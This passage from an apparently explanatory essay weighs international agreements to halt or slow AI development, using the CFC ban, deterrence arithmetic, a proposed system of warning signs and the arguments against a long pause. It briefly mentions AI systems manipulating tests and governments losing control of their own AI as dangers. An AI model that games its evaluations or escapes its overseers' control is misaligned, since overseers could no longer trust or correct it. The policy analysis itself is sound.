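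A successful violation might also be impossible to undo. Authorities can shut an illegal CFC factory, though the gas it has already released will last for decades. A company can copy a trained model in hours, and researchers can't unlearn a better training method. If the model gave its owner a decisive military advantage, other countries might no longer be able to punish the violation, so the loss from being caught, L, would shrink as the gain grew. This would be worse than the last row of the table above, which keeps the penalty at 50.

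The danger to the violator itself could also help an AI agreement. The owner of a CFC factory bore almost none of the damage it caused, because that damage was spread over the whole world, but a government that lost control of its own AI could be among the first victims. Suppose the banned model is worth 200 if all goes well but has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the violator 1,000. The expected value of building it is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 80. With A at 70, the temptation falls from 130 to 10, and even inspectors who arrive too late to stop the project need only a 10 percent chance of detecting it. These numbers are also illustrative, and the reasoning applies only to a government that believes in the danger and thinks its own restraint would reduce it. A government that expects a rival to build the model anyway would avoid little of the danger by stopping.

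Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, bases a proposal on this shared interest. The United States and China would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing more AI research by itself or trying to manipulate tests. Both would slow or pause specified work when the signs showed that danger was growing faster than the safeguards. This would restrict them less than a permanent cap. However, they would have to agree in advance on how to measure the signs, and whichever country was ahead when the signs appeared would have the most to lose by admitting that they had.

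### The case against an agreement

Even an agreement that every party kept could do harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is roughly right, a halt of several decades would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up benefits and hurt industry and financial markets, but they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies it. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent, or doubts that a halt would lower it, could reasonably conclude that the treaty isn't justified.

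Enforcement could also threaten people's freedom. Governments would track researchers, monitor their work computers and perhaps imprison people for publishing mathematics. Scher's list includes sting operations and lie detectors, though he warns that some of the methods may prove undesirable. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligent AI could give a few people far more power than these inspections would. That is a serious answer if superintelligence is close, but otherwise the surveillance would reduce people's freedom now to prevent a distant harm.

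People also disagree about when to halt. Safety researchers need capable models to study, and Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to make extra time useful, which supports a slowdown now but not necessarily a long halt. Scher and colleagues would let researchers study existing models. Some problems may appear only in stronger models, but Scher and colleagues reply that by the time those exist, it may be too late to recover from a mistake.

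An agreement with weak inspections might also be worse than none, because the parties that obeyed would fall behind the one that cheated. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The worry about cheating has some historical support, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. A slowdown of a few months carries less risk that the honest party will fall behind than a halt of many years, but it also provides less time for safety work.
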